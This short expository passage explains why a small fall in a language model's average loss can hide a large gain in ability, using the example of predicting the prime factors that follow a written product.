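A small fall in average loss can also hide a large gain in ability, because most words in a text are easy to predict or depend on the writer's whim, and only a few require hard thinking. For example, someone with a computer can quickly choose two very large prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product alone, a model would have to factor it, and with large enough numbers no known method on an ordinary computer could do so within a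 human lifetime. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need abilities that none of the writers had.
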